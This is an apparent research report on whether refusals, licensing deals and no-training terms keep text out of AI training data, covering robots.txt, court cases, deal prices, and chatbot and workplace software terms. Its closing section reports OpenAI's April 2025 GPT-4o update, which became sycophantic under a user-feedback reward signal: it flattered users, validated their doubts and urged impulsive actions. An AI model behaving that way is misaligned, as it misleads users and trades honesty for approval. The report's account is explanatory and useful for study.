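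### Copies from other sources

The newspaper's robots.txt file covers only addresses on its own site. If another website has reprinted the well article and allows every crawler, CCBot can copy the text there without breaking either site's robots.txt rules.

Images get separated from their owners' refusals even more easily. The newspaper might store its photograph of the well with a cloud company, at an address with a different robots.txt file and different terms of service. CommonPool kept each image's address but not the address of the page where it appeared. Of the images from the 50 largest domains, 27 percent came from content delivery networks and another 19 percent from website hosting services. For these images, Lee and colleagues often could not determine the original page's terms.

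Some images come with a sign of refusal, such as a copyright notice or a watermark. Lee and colleagues estimate that 122 million English samples in the full collection contain a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata, and that 9 to 13 percent of all images have a watermark. Developers would need software that reliably detects these marks, which is hard. LAION-5B, an older collection that overlaps with CommonPool, comes with an automatic watermark score for each image. Lee and colleagues checked this score by hand at the standard threshold. Their results suggest that filtering with it would remove about 51 percent of the watermarked images, and that only about 34 percent of the images removed would have a watermark.

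A developer can also buy text that someone else scraped. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a legal paper, calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it addresses only direct scraping. A company's crawler can obey every rule while the company gets the same pages from a supplier whose crawler did not. Bannister made the same complaint about the shared training opt-out line. It is unknown how much refused text enters training this way, since published summaries such as Anthropic's do not identify the suppliers.

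### Pages that a chatbot reads without training on them

If a chatbot's answer about the well closely follows the 2021 article, the answer may come from retrieval, so the newspaper's owner can't conclude from it alone that the company trained on the article despite the refusal. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested where chatbots get such text. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visiting bot different details. One bot might read that a woman came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked chatbots about the sites, and the details in the answers revealed which bot had supplied the page.

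Of the 18 chatbots that returned usable answers, 10 repeated details that only a search engine's crawler had received. Some of these chatbots had no publicly documented connection to the search engine. Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen, for example, returned text served to Google's crawler. A website owner who wants to prevent this may have to remove the site from the search engine altogether, which few businesses can realistically do.

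After the sites had been online for two months, Seiden and colleagues took 10 of them down and put a complete robots.txt ban on the other 10. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, was the only one that stopped in both cases. This does not show that the others broke the rules, because bots had already collected the pages before the ban. Seiden and colleagues did not test sites that had a ban from their first day, and they followed each change for only two weeks. Their results are about retrieval, as are those of the earlier studies they cite on chatbots' scrapers, including *Do Generative AI Assistants Respect robots.txt?* (Lopez-Fonseca and colleagues, 2026).

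Publishers complain that voluntary signals are too weak, and much of the evidence for this is also about retrieval. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that chatbots retrieved material from publishers that had blocked their crawlers. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent two quarters earlier. TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots, so it benefits from alarming numbers. Its figure also combines all AI bots, so it could rise because people ask chatbots to open more pages, even if every training crawler obeyed robots.txt.

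The companies reply that fetching a page at a person's request is different from crawling it. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because users initiate the visits. Perplexity says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt for the same reason, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator says. By that measure, in the first half of 2026 ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt.

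The reply is partly reasonable. People have always used software to open web pages, and reading a page to answer one question does not put it in a training set. But a publisher loses a visitor when the chatbot answers instead, and robots.txt does not cover what the company may do with the fetched text afterward. The complaint about training is weakest against GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which obeyed robots.txt in the tests. It is much stronger against crawlers that don't check the file and against companies that obtain the text without crawling the site.

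### What gives a refusal legal force

The EU's AI Act gives copyright reservations legal weight, but which refusals count is still unsettled. A code of practice helps developers meet their duties under the act, but Lawenda notes that following the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law. The code also does not invalidate reservations that owners express by appropriate means other than robots.txt. The European Commission consulted on a list of recognized opt-out protocols between December 2025 and January 2026, but had not published one by October.

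The most important court case on the form of a refusal was brought by the photographer Robert Kneschke. He sued LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, for copying one of his photographs from an image agency's website. The agency's terms, written in ordinary prose, prohibited automated copying. In 2024 a lower court suggested that such prose might be machine-readable, since software can now interpret it. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled against Kneschke because, according to CEPIC's *German federal court to hear landmark AI training copyright case*, he had not shown that the prohibition was machine-readable when LAION used the photograph. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls the judgment the first in which a court substantively addressed what "machine-readable" means for AI.

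The ruling could leave a lot of text in the data. More than a third of the tokens that Longpre and colleagues audited came from sites that had restrictive terms but didn't fully block any AI organization in robots.txt. If those terms don't count as reservations, Article 4 lets developers mine the text. Owners might still be able to enforce the terms as a contract, because the directive doesn't stop contracts from overriding the Article 4 exception.

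The court also held that nobody can opt out of mining for scientific research, as heise online's *AI Training* reports. LAION qualified for the research exception even though AI companies may train on its dataset, because the court found that those companies have no decisive influence on LAION, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*. A picture can therefore lawfully enter a public research dataset even if its owner refused in valid machine-readable form. A company that downloads the picture for commercial training makes a new copy and would presumably need its own legal basis, but the court did not have to decide whether that training is lawful. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on the appeal on December 17, 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

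Even a robots.txt refusal may fail in court. Lawenda describes a 2024 case about a news monitoring service in which the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. If other courts agreed, the newspaper's three rules might not reserve its rights against a fourth company. The Budapest Court of Appeal, however, accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine.

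American law gives less weight to the refusal than to how the developer got its copy. *Putting GenAI on Notice* says that ignoring robots.txt is not clearly illegal. In 2025 two federal trial judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on copyrighted books was fair use, but, as Lee and colleagues note, the companies' alleged use of pirated copies remained in dispute. Other courts don't have to follow these rulings. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement gives developers a strong reason to buy the books they use. It does not help the newspaper, because the claims were about pirated books, not web pages whose owners had opted out.

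### What leaves the data and what comes back

When a newspaper refuses to let AI developers train on its work, the refusal reliably removes only text published afterward, and only from the training data of developers whose crawlers obey, as long as nobody else copies or sells the text. Suppose a local newspaper reported in 2021 that a town's well was contaminated, and later refused. The 2021 article is already in the archives. If the town cleaned up the well in 2025 and only this newspaper reported it, a model trained in 2026 might have learned that the water was contaminated but not that it is now safe to drink. Retrieval could correct the answer, unless the newspaper has blocked that too.

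Many other refusals only delay a text's entry into training data. Blocking a few crawlers by name keeps a page from the companies that run them only until they get it from a reprint, a data supplier or a research dataset. The owner can also sell a license later. Blocking crawlers at the server stops more of them than robots.txt does, but neither method removes copies already made.

Outsiders can look up a page in a public collection such as CommonPool, but the evidence they can gather about a closed model rarely establishes whether it was trained on that page. A newspaper's server logs show whether GPTBot visited, but not whether OpenAI has an older copy of an article. If a chatbot gives a detail from the article, the detail may have come from the article itself, a reprint or a search result retrieved a second earlier. If the chatbot cannot give the detail, the article may still have been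 in its training data, because models do not retain everything they are trained on.

Seiden and colleagues suggest their method could eventually trace training as well. A site owner would give each crawler different invented details, wait for new models, and question them with web search turned off. This would work only for pages the owner prepared in advance, so it could not show what happened to an article from 2021.

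## What licensing deals put back

A website that turns away crawlers can still sell its text. Reddit used to let crawlers copy its pages. According to the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it then began to require authorization, signed major deals with Google and OpenAI, and took action against companies that scraped it without a deal. If the contract allows training, a sale returns the text to the buyer's training data, but not to anyone else's. How much withheld text returns to training data therefore depends on which rights the contracts grant and which owners find buyers.

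### What the buyer may do with the text

A licensing deal can grant rights to train on text, use it for retrieval, and display summaries, quotations and links. Some deals open an archive, often including paywalled articles. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that a few deals are exclusive, which stops the seller from licensing the same text to a competitor, but most are not.

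Of these rights, only the right to train changes what the model learns. If the local newspaper that reported on the contaminated well sold OpenAI only a retrieval right, ChatGPT could use its articles until the contract ended, but the model wouldn't learn from how the paper's reporters question officials or correct their own mistakes. If the newspaper sold a training right, the model would keep what it had learned after the contract ended.

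Contracts combine these rights in different ways. Under its 2024 deal with OpenAI, the Financial Times supplies articles from both sides of its paywall for training, according to CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024). *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Wolff, Sholder and Safran, 2026) describes a deal that lets Amazon train on New York Times stories and excerpt them in products such as Alexa, and another that brings real-time news from the Associated Press (AP) into Google's Gemini chatbot. The Guardian's announcement of its deal with OpenAI doesn't mention training, as Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* points out. An announcement can leave out rights that the contract includes, so outsiders often can't tell whether a deal affects training.

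Many buyers are paying for access to the text more than for permission to learn from it. Reema Selhi of DACS, a British organization that manages artists' copyrights, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025 that Getty Images' agreement with the AI search company Perplexity gave Perplexity high-quality images and metadata, and was not a copyright license from which artists benefit. The law professor Matthew Sag similarly points out in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025) that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and so could never sue for infringement. A company that thinks American law already lets it train on public pages has little reason to pay for them, but it may pay for text it cannot reach.

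The UK government found that most reported deals are mainly for restricted or privately held material. Much of what developers buy was therefore probably never in a web crawl, so it adds new material to the training data but does not replace the open pages whose owners have refused consent.

### How many deals there are

The media analyst Rob Kelly keeps the most current public list of AI content licensing deals. In June 2026 it had 91 publicly announced or reported deals, including 48 for news, 16 for music or audio and 12 for images or video (*AI Content Licensing Deals*, Media and the Machine, 2026). By September it had 99 (*What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, The Media Copilot, 2026).

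Other lists are much longer. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports about 280 deals by April 2026, and Music Week's *BPI report* cites research that found 274 across the creative industries. Brown (2025), in *Platforms and Publishers*, had confirmed 100 deals by February 2025, covering 704 news brands. The trackers evidently differ in what they count as a deal. None can count secret deals, and a former Meta dealmaker told Kelly there could be 50 to 100 of those for every public one. That is only a guess, but the public deals are a small and perhaps unusual sample.

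Training rights are becoming less central to licensing deals. Kelly says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in about 40 to 50 percent of deals. Deals for live access or attribution rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. In June he projected 34 for 2026, out of 36 deals in all.

The decline may be smaller than it appears from these numbers, because a deal can include training without emphasizing it. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* reports that 2025 agreements typically allowed training. Kelly himself doesn't think developers have finished buying training data. Still, the number of deals and the money spent on them are poor measures of how much text returns to training, because a growing share of both is for using text to answer users' questions.

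### Who sells, and for how much

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public deals. News accounts for the most, with 26, followed by images with 16, academic work with 15 and user posts on sites such as Reddit with 14. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73. Anthropic was late to news deals and first paid a news publisher, AP, in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026).

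The prices below come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, except the price of News Corp's deal with Meta, which comes from *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

| Seller | Buyer | Date | Reported price | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Users' posts, for search and training |
| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | New and archived articles from The Wall Street Journal, The Times and others |
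| HarperCollins | Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 per book, split equally with the author | Nonfiction books, for training |
| New York Times | Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million a year | News, recipes and sports, for excerpts and training |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Articles for Meta's AI products |

Academic publishers and image libraries earn comparable sums. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list $23 million for Wiley's scientific content, licensed to Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity, and $25–30 million for each deal the image library Shutterstock made with Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple.

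Most sellers don't even publish the price. Jia and colleagues found no sum for 57 of the 73 deals they studied, and the disclosed sums totaled only $677.3 million. Condé Nast's deal with Meta became known because the company's departing chief executive mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. An executive at the magazine publisher People Inc. has called its contract with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", but Meta's partners have otherwise disclosed little about how their deals work.

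Secrecy makes it hard to say what even the best-known contracts allow. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's deal with OpenAI as exclusive, yet News Corp later signed with Meta. Either the exclusivity must have had limits or the contract changed, but the public can't tell which.

The people who wrote the text are seldom parties to the sale. Of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 17 set aside none of the money for the original creators, such as News Corp's journalists, Reddit's users and Wiley's researchers. Le Monde, by contrast, gives its journalists 25 percent of the revenue, a share they won through their union.

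### Why small owners are missing

Negotiating a contract takes time and lawyers, even for a small archive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that the image library Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures for about $6 million, at two to four cents each. At that price, a photographer with 2,000 pictures would earn $40 to $80, less than a lawyer would charge to read the contract. Sag argues that any single work adds almost nothing to a corpus of trillions of tokens, so it is worthwhile for a developer to negotiate a license only with an owner who has clear rights to a large collection.

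These large owners don't have enough text to replace the open web. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and Sag calculates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce that much. A developer also couldn't afford to buy that much text at book prices. HarperCollins's price works out at nearly four cents per token for a book of about 100,000 words, so the whole corpus would cost more than $500 billion. Ordinary web pages would sell for far less, but someone would still have to find and pay millions of owners.

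Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights, disagrees that licensing is impractical. He told the Lords committee that AI companies choose not to license, and that his former employer, Stability AI, had licensed 800,000 songs in one revenue-sharing deal. He is right that developers could buy more than they do. The UK government estimates that the whole training data market's revenue in 2024 was about 1 percent of global investment in AI. But Stability AI could license that many songs at once because a single audio company offered them all, which supports Sag's point about large collections.

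Many small copyright owners would sell licenses if they could. In a DACS survey of 1,000 artists, 84 percent said they would license their work for AI if paid. DACS offers a bank of about 200,000 images, some available nowhere else, but no AI company has been willing to pay for it. Selhi says this is because the companies think they can get such images for free. Among independent British record labels, 77 percent are open to licensing and 16 percent are exploring it, according to Interspace Music's *BPI Report Outlines AI Licensing Recommendations*. The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) noted that deals for scholarly work had so far been unavailable to small and medium-sized publishers. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are worst off, because big ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want to be discovered.

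The evidence on language is weaker. Jia and colleagues warn that their list leans toward large, English-language and American deals, partly because so many other deals are private. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that publishers in other languages also sell, including Le Monde in France, Axel Springer in Germany and Folha in Brazil, which settled a lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement. All three are among the largest publishers in their countries, so even these non-English deals fit the pattern of deals going to large publishers.

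### Selling without negotiating

Standard prices and shared contracts could bring in owners who can't afford a negotiation. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl lets a website set a price that AI companies must pay to crawl it. TollBit runs a marketplace where publishers set rates for AI access. *AI is eating your journalism* (Kunova, 2026) found that in August 2026, Pay Per Crawl was still in private beta and TollBit listed more than 8,000 publishers.

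A listing shows that a publisher is willing to sell, but not that anyone has bought. As far as Kelly knew, ProRata, another company that promises publishers a share of AI revenue, had not paid its publishers as of September 2026. A posted price removes the need to negotiate, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to pay for one small site when similar pages are free.

Collective licensing goes further, because the buyer pays one organization for everything its members publish. The Really Simple Licensing (RSL) standard began in 2025 as a way for websites to state license terms that software can read. The organization behind it also negotiates for publishers and took the name Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026. More than 3,000 media brands and publishers take part, according to the Japanese trade press report *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026).

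Yahoo is the first customer. It pays a blanket fee that rises with its revenue, but the collective's co-founder Doug Leeds would not tell Guaglione the amount (*Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). Publishers of any size can join the collective, and their share depends on how much of their content Yahoo uses and whether it credits them. Guaglione also cites a Mather Economics estimate, based on an economic model rather than actual payments, that collective licenses could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue.

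The Yahoo deal changes nothing for training data, because Yahoo is paying for content that its search tool Scout uses in answers (Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*). Collective licensing is more practical for search because a search tool can record which articles it fetched for an answer, and payments can be based on that record. Sag notes that no reliable method can trace a trained model's output to the works that influenced it. He expects a collective license for training to act like a tax, with most of the money going to large owners who already have deals.

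Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency hoped to launch a license for AI training, fine-tuning and retrieval within a year, its lawyer Serena Dederding told a House of Lords committee in December 2025. The agency had consulted bodies that represent more than 4,500 publishers and about 130,000 authors, whose members would have to opt in. The license would cover only text, because DACS and the other artists' organization in the agency had not joined. Dederding described interest from businesses that want to train small models for their own use. Even if those businesses buy the license, it might add nothing to the training data of the largest chatbots.

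### Whether purchases restore the mix

Some evidence suggests that licensing deals replace what refusals remove. News sites led the rise in full bans that Longpre and colleagues measured, and news is also what AI companies license most. The UK government finds that buyers will pay for restricted data if it is valuable to them and they can't get it elsewhere, so they have a motive to fill gaps. Deals for Wiley's journals and HarperCollins's books probably add specialist writing that web crawls largely miss.

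But licensing can restore the share of news in the training data without restoring every kind of news. Suppose two national publishers have 1,000 articles each, 100 local newspapers have 10 articles each, and all of them refuse to let their articles be used for training. A developer that then licenses both national archives gets back two thirds of the articles, but none from the local newspapers. If it gives each licensed article extra weight to make up for the missing third, the share of news returns to normal, but the local reporting is still missing.

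Some licensing deals add little new text. Kelly's June list includes six deals with Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, but anyone may already copy Wikipedia's text under a free license. A license for AP's stories may also cover much that other websites have already reprinted. The buyer may still get cleaner or faster delivery.

How much a model learns from licensed text depends on how the developer uses it as well as on its size. At the rate implied by Sag's calculation, 175 years of the New York Times would be about 8 billion tokens, less than a tenth of one percent of Llama 3's training data. But a developer can repeat a small source many times in pretraining or use it in post-training, where a few good examples may matter more than volume.

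No published study has measured whether licensed text restores the missing mix in a deployed model. To measure this, researchers would need to know what the developer bought, how it weighted the text, and how a similar model behaves without it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that no public data links each company's training sets to its models' performance. There is clearer evidence that the deals mostly pay owners of large collections or of text that is hard to get elsewhere.

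## What no-training terms keep out of workplace and chat data

Most of what people write at work, such as incident reports, emails and comments on a colleague's draft, is never published, so AI companies can't license it from publishers. It sits in business software, and some of it now passes through chatbots. Whether an AI company may train on it depends largely on which account the writer uses. If an accountant uses her personal ChatGPT account to ask about a suspicious invoice, her question may be used to train a later model. If she uses her firm's account, it probably won't be, because OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts unless the customer agrees.

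### What AI companies may do with conversations

The OpenAI terms below come from two of its help pages, *How your data is used to improve model performance* and one on its consumer services. The terms for Claude come from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The terms for Google's and Microsoft's chatbots come from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which is based on the policies in force in May 2025. An API (programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.

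| Company | Accounts | May it train on the conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare; API | Only if the organization opts in |
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | Yes, if the user's training setting is on |
| Anthropic | Claude for Work, Government and Education; API | Consumer setting doesn't apply; the commercial terms decide |
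| Google | Gemini for consumers | Yes, by default (May 2025) |
| Microsoft | Copilot for consumers | Yes, by default (May 2025) |

King and colleagues studied only consumer chatbots, so their study doesn't cover how Google and Microsoft use business, school, government and API data. OpenAI's two help pages don't mention government accounts.

OpenAI does not train on organizations' data by default, but a company that uses the API can choose to share its feedback, its evaluation and fine-tuning data, or all its inputs and outputs. It can do this for a single project or for the whole organization.

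Even if a user has opted out of training on a personal account, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer in it. A nurse who gives a thumbs down to a wrong dosage may therefore make everything she typed about the patient in that conversation available for training. Chats in ChatGPT's temporary mode are not used for training. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate control for full coding environments that the ordinary ChatGPT setting does not change.

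Anthropic changed its consumer terms on August 28, 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic previously trained on users' chats only if they had turned on the training setting. After the change, it could train on them unless users turned the setting off. Anthropic presented this as a new choice for users, which is fair, since existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by October 8 to keep using Claude. The setting covers new chats and old ones the user resumes. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the setting is on and for 30 days if it is off, and it excludes deleted conversations from future training.

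The change did not apply to services under Anthropic's commercial terms, including Claude bought through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* shows the same division between consumer and commercial services in July 2026. The division depends on who holds the account, not on whether anyone pays for it. A self-employed architect with a Max subscription is a consumer under these terms, while an architect at a large practice with a Claude for Work account is not.

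King and colleagues concluded that all six American developers they examined appeared to train on consumer chats by default. For Anthropic, this fits the terms after the August change better than the earlier terms Wheeler describes. Some of the six offered no way to opt out, and four appeared to include children's chats. The findings about training are tentative because the policies were often vague about what the companies did.

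### The software in which work is stored

Chatbot conversations include only the work that people bring to them. Far more work is stored in code repositories, chat archives and project trackers, and in 2026 two of the best-known makers of this software expanded their right to train on it.

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts code and sells a coding assistant called Copilot. On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that from April 24 it would train on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. The data includes what programmers type, the suggestions they accept or modify, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, and file names. GitHub exempts Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and any repository that an enterprise owns. Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free are also exempt, according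 to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. GitHub does not collect stored code from private repositories, but when someone uses Copilot on private code, GitHub may train on the parts that Copilot processes.

Employers can further restrict which data is used for training. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows Copilot on university code only under licenses the university manages. Anyone using a personal plan needs prior written approval and must turn training off. Code written at such an employer stays out of training even if the programmer would have shared it.

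GitHub had already been training on the interactions of Microsoft's own employees, and it reports that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. This evidence comes from the product's seller, and programmers can accept code that later turns out to be insecure. Still, it suggests that a model can learn things from records of real work that it had not learned from public code and hand-written examples. Training on employees' interactions also gives a developer workplace data without asking any customer, but this data reflects the habits of a large software company, which may not be much use to a model advising a pharmacist.

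Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track tasks, and Confluence, which they use to write shared documents. Until August 17, 2026, it used each customer's data only to improve that customer's own service. It now uses customer data to improve its products for everyone, on terms that depend on the customer's plan. Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* distinguishes content, such as the text of a page or a comment on a task, from metadata, such as the complexity of a page or search phrases that many customers use.

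| Customer's highest plan | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Free or Standard | On, no opt-out | On, can opt out |
| Premium | On, no opt-out | Off, can opt in |
| Enterprise | On, can opt out | Off, can opt in |

Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* excludes government customers, organizations that must comply with HIPAA (the American health privacy law) and some financial firms. It includes schools and universities, even state-run ones. UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* also lists customers that manage their own encryption keys as excluded, and says the exclusions mostly favor specialized or expensive arrangements.

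Suppose the engineer who passed a pump she should have failed records the mistake as a task in Jira. If she works for a small contractor on the Standard plan, Atlassian may use her text unless an administrator has objected. At a large firm on the Enterprise plan, Atlassian may use it only if an administrator has agreed, and at a city-owned utility it may not use it at all. Whether Atlassian may use the same text therefore depends on the employer's software plan and legal status.

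A model may learn little about admitting mistakes even from the contractor's text. Atlassian removes names and aggregates the data before using it, and it drops extracted phrases that are rare across customers. This keeps a phrase like "vacation policy" but probably removes one engineer's explanation of a bad inspection. Atlassian says it will use the data to, for example, improve search results and suggest the next step in a task, which is very different from training a general chatbot.

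Atlassian goes further than the chatbot companies when a customer later opts out of training. It promises to remove the customer's content from its datasets within 30 days and metadata within 90, and to retrain any models it trained on that data. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations.

Slack, the workplace chat service, comes closest to ruling out training on customer data altogether. Its help page says that Slack never trains generative models on customers' messages or files, and that the models it uses to rank search results and recommend channels do not train on them either. Slack's *Privacy Principles* makes the same promise about generative models, but says that Slack's systems analyze messages and files to develop features such as emoji and channel recommendations. Customers therefore cannot tell from the two pages whether the ranking and recommendation models train on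 their data. Both pages rule out training generative models on it, so an admission of error in a Slack channel will not reach a language model's training data through Slack itself.

### Whether ordinary contracts already allow training

Explicit promises like Slack's may be less common than contracts that never mention AI. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) argues that many business software contracts implicitly permit training. Clauses written before generative AI let a supplier use customer data to "improve" or "enhance" its products, and training a model on that data can count as an improvement unless the customer has negotiated a limit.

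This is a plausible reading of the clauses. The evidence that the problem is widespread comes from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. It found that 92 percent of AI contracts claim rights to use data beyond what the service needs, compared with 63 percent of contracts across the market. But those rights need not involve training. They would also cover a supplier that counts how many customers open a menu and uses the count to redesign it. A supplier may also hold a right without having used it. The 92 percent figure gives a company's lawyers a reason to reread the contract, but it is almost no evidence of how much workplace text has entered a model.

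A supplier that relies on such a clause also takes a legal risk. PYMNTS cites a 2024 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collects data under one set of privacy promises and then quietly rewrites them to permit AI training. That gives suppliers some reason to announce their changes, as GitHub and Atlassian did.

While many websites were closing to AI training, Anthropic, GitHub and Atlassian all expanded their permission to train on data from personal accounts and small businesses within a twelve-month period. This consent is weak, since each company relies at least partly on people not changing a setting. If account holders behave like the website owners Lawenda studied, who mostly kept their platform's default, most will let their data be used for training. Organizations with a legal department and an expensive plan will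 mostly keep theirs out.

### Whose conversations are left

The conversations developers can train on therefore come mainly from individuals who manage their own accounts and have left sharing on, plus conversations that somebody rated. A hospital's ChatGPT workspace is missing unless the hospital opted in, and so are the API requests from an insurer's software for drafting claims letters. Developers can also get workplace material from sources such as the archives of closed companies and paid expert work, but this material does not come from their customers' daily use.

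OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT has a similar gap, and its sampling limits show who is absent. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a random sample of messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, drawn only from the consumer plans, which were then Free, Plus and Pro. Keegan, in *Here’s how people are actually using ChatGPT*, puts the sample at about a million messages and adds that it was limited to logged-in adults who had not opted out of training. OpenAI has continued the work as a regular data release, which also excludes conversations that users have deleted.

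These rules define a research sample, which may differ from the text OpenAI trains on. For instance, the sample contains no minors, but according to OpenAI's help page, parents can control whether conversations from a teenager's linked account are used to improve its models. Both the sample and the training text exclude people who opted out and organizations' accounts, except for conversations that users rated and data that organizations chose to share.

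Within the sample, messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total. But Chatterji and colleagues found that educated people in highly paid professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, even on these personal plans. Writing was the most common work task, at 42 percent of work messages, and mostly involved improving text the user had supplied. A lawyer who asks for a more polite version of a letter to a client provides some evidence of how lawyers write to clients. She is less likely to include how her supervising partner reacted to the draft, or what happened after she sent it.

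It is hard to say how much work is missing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, states that leaving out enterprise and Codex use likely underrepresents business and technical work. OpenAI's update for the first quarter of 2026 says the same of workplace and educational use, but neither estimates the gap.

There appear to be no published figures on who opts out of training. Even a reliable overall rate would reveal little about who is missing, because the rate could be low even if nearly everyone in one profession opted out. People with a duty of confidentiality probably opt out more often than others because they have more to lose, but most of them may never have opened the settings page.

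Some workplace data may be lost before no-training terms apply, because workers never enter it into a chatbot. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers about the tasks they use AI for and compared the answers with chat logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. They found that people used AI less in some occupations and tasks than the nature of the work would predict, and they suggest that compliance rules and data privacy may be among the obstacles.

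The same comparison gives reason not to treat any one company's logs as a picture of work. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 in how often they recorded each task, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Opt-outs and missing business accounts probably don't explain all of this disagreement, since Bick and colleagues attribute much of it to the difficulty of deciding which occupational task a chat belongs to. A request to shorten a paragraph, for example, could come from a journalist, a paralegal or a student.

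### The GPT-4o episode

If the people who give feedback are unrepresentative, that should matter most where feedback directly shapes a model's behavior. Feedback had that effect in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail.

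In post-training, OpenAI combines several reward signals to decide which of a model's answers are better. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The model's behavior depends on the weight each signal gets.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can answer candidly or with flattery. The established signals give the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the click signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.60. The two answers tie when clicks count for 37.5 percent. Giving clicks more weight can therefore make flattery score higher even if nobody wants a sycophantic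 model and users' opinions stay the same.

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes a similar mechanism. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

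OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a trial liked it, as one would expect if users liked being agreed with. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

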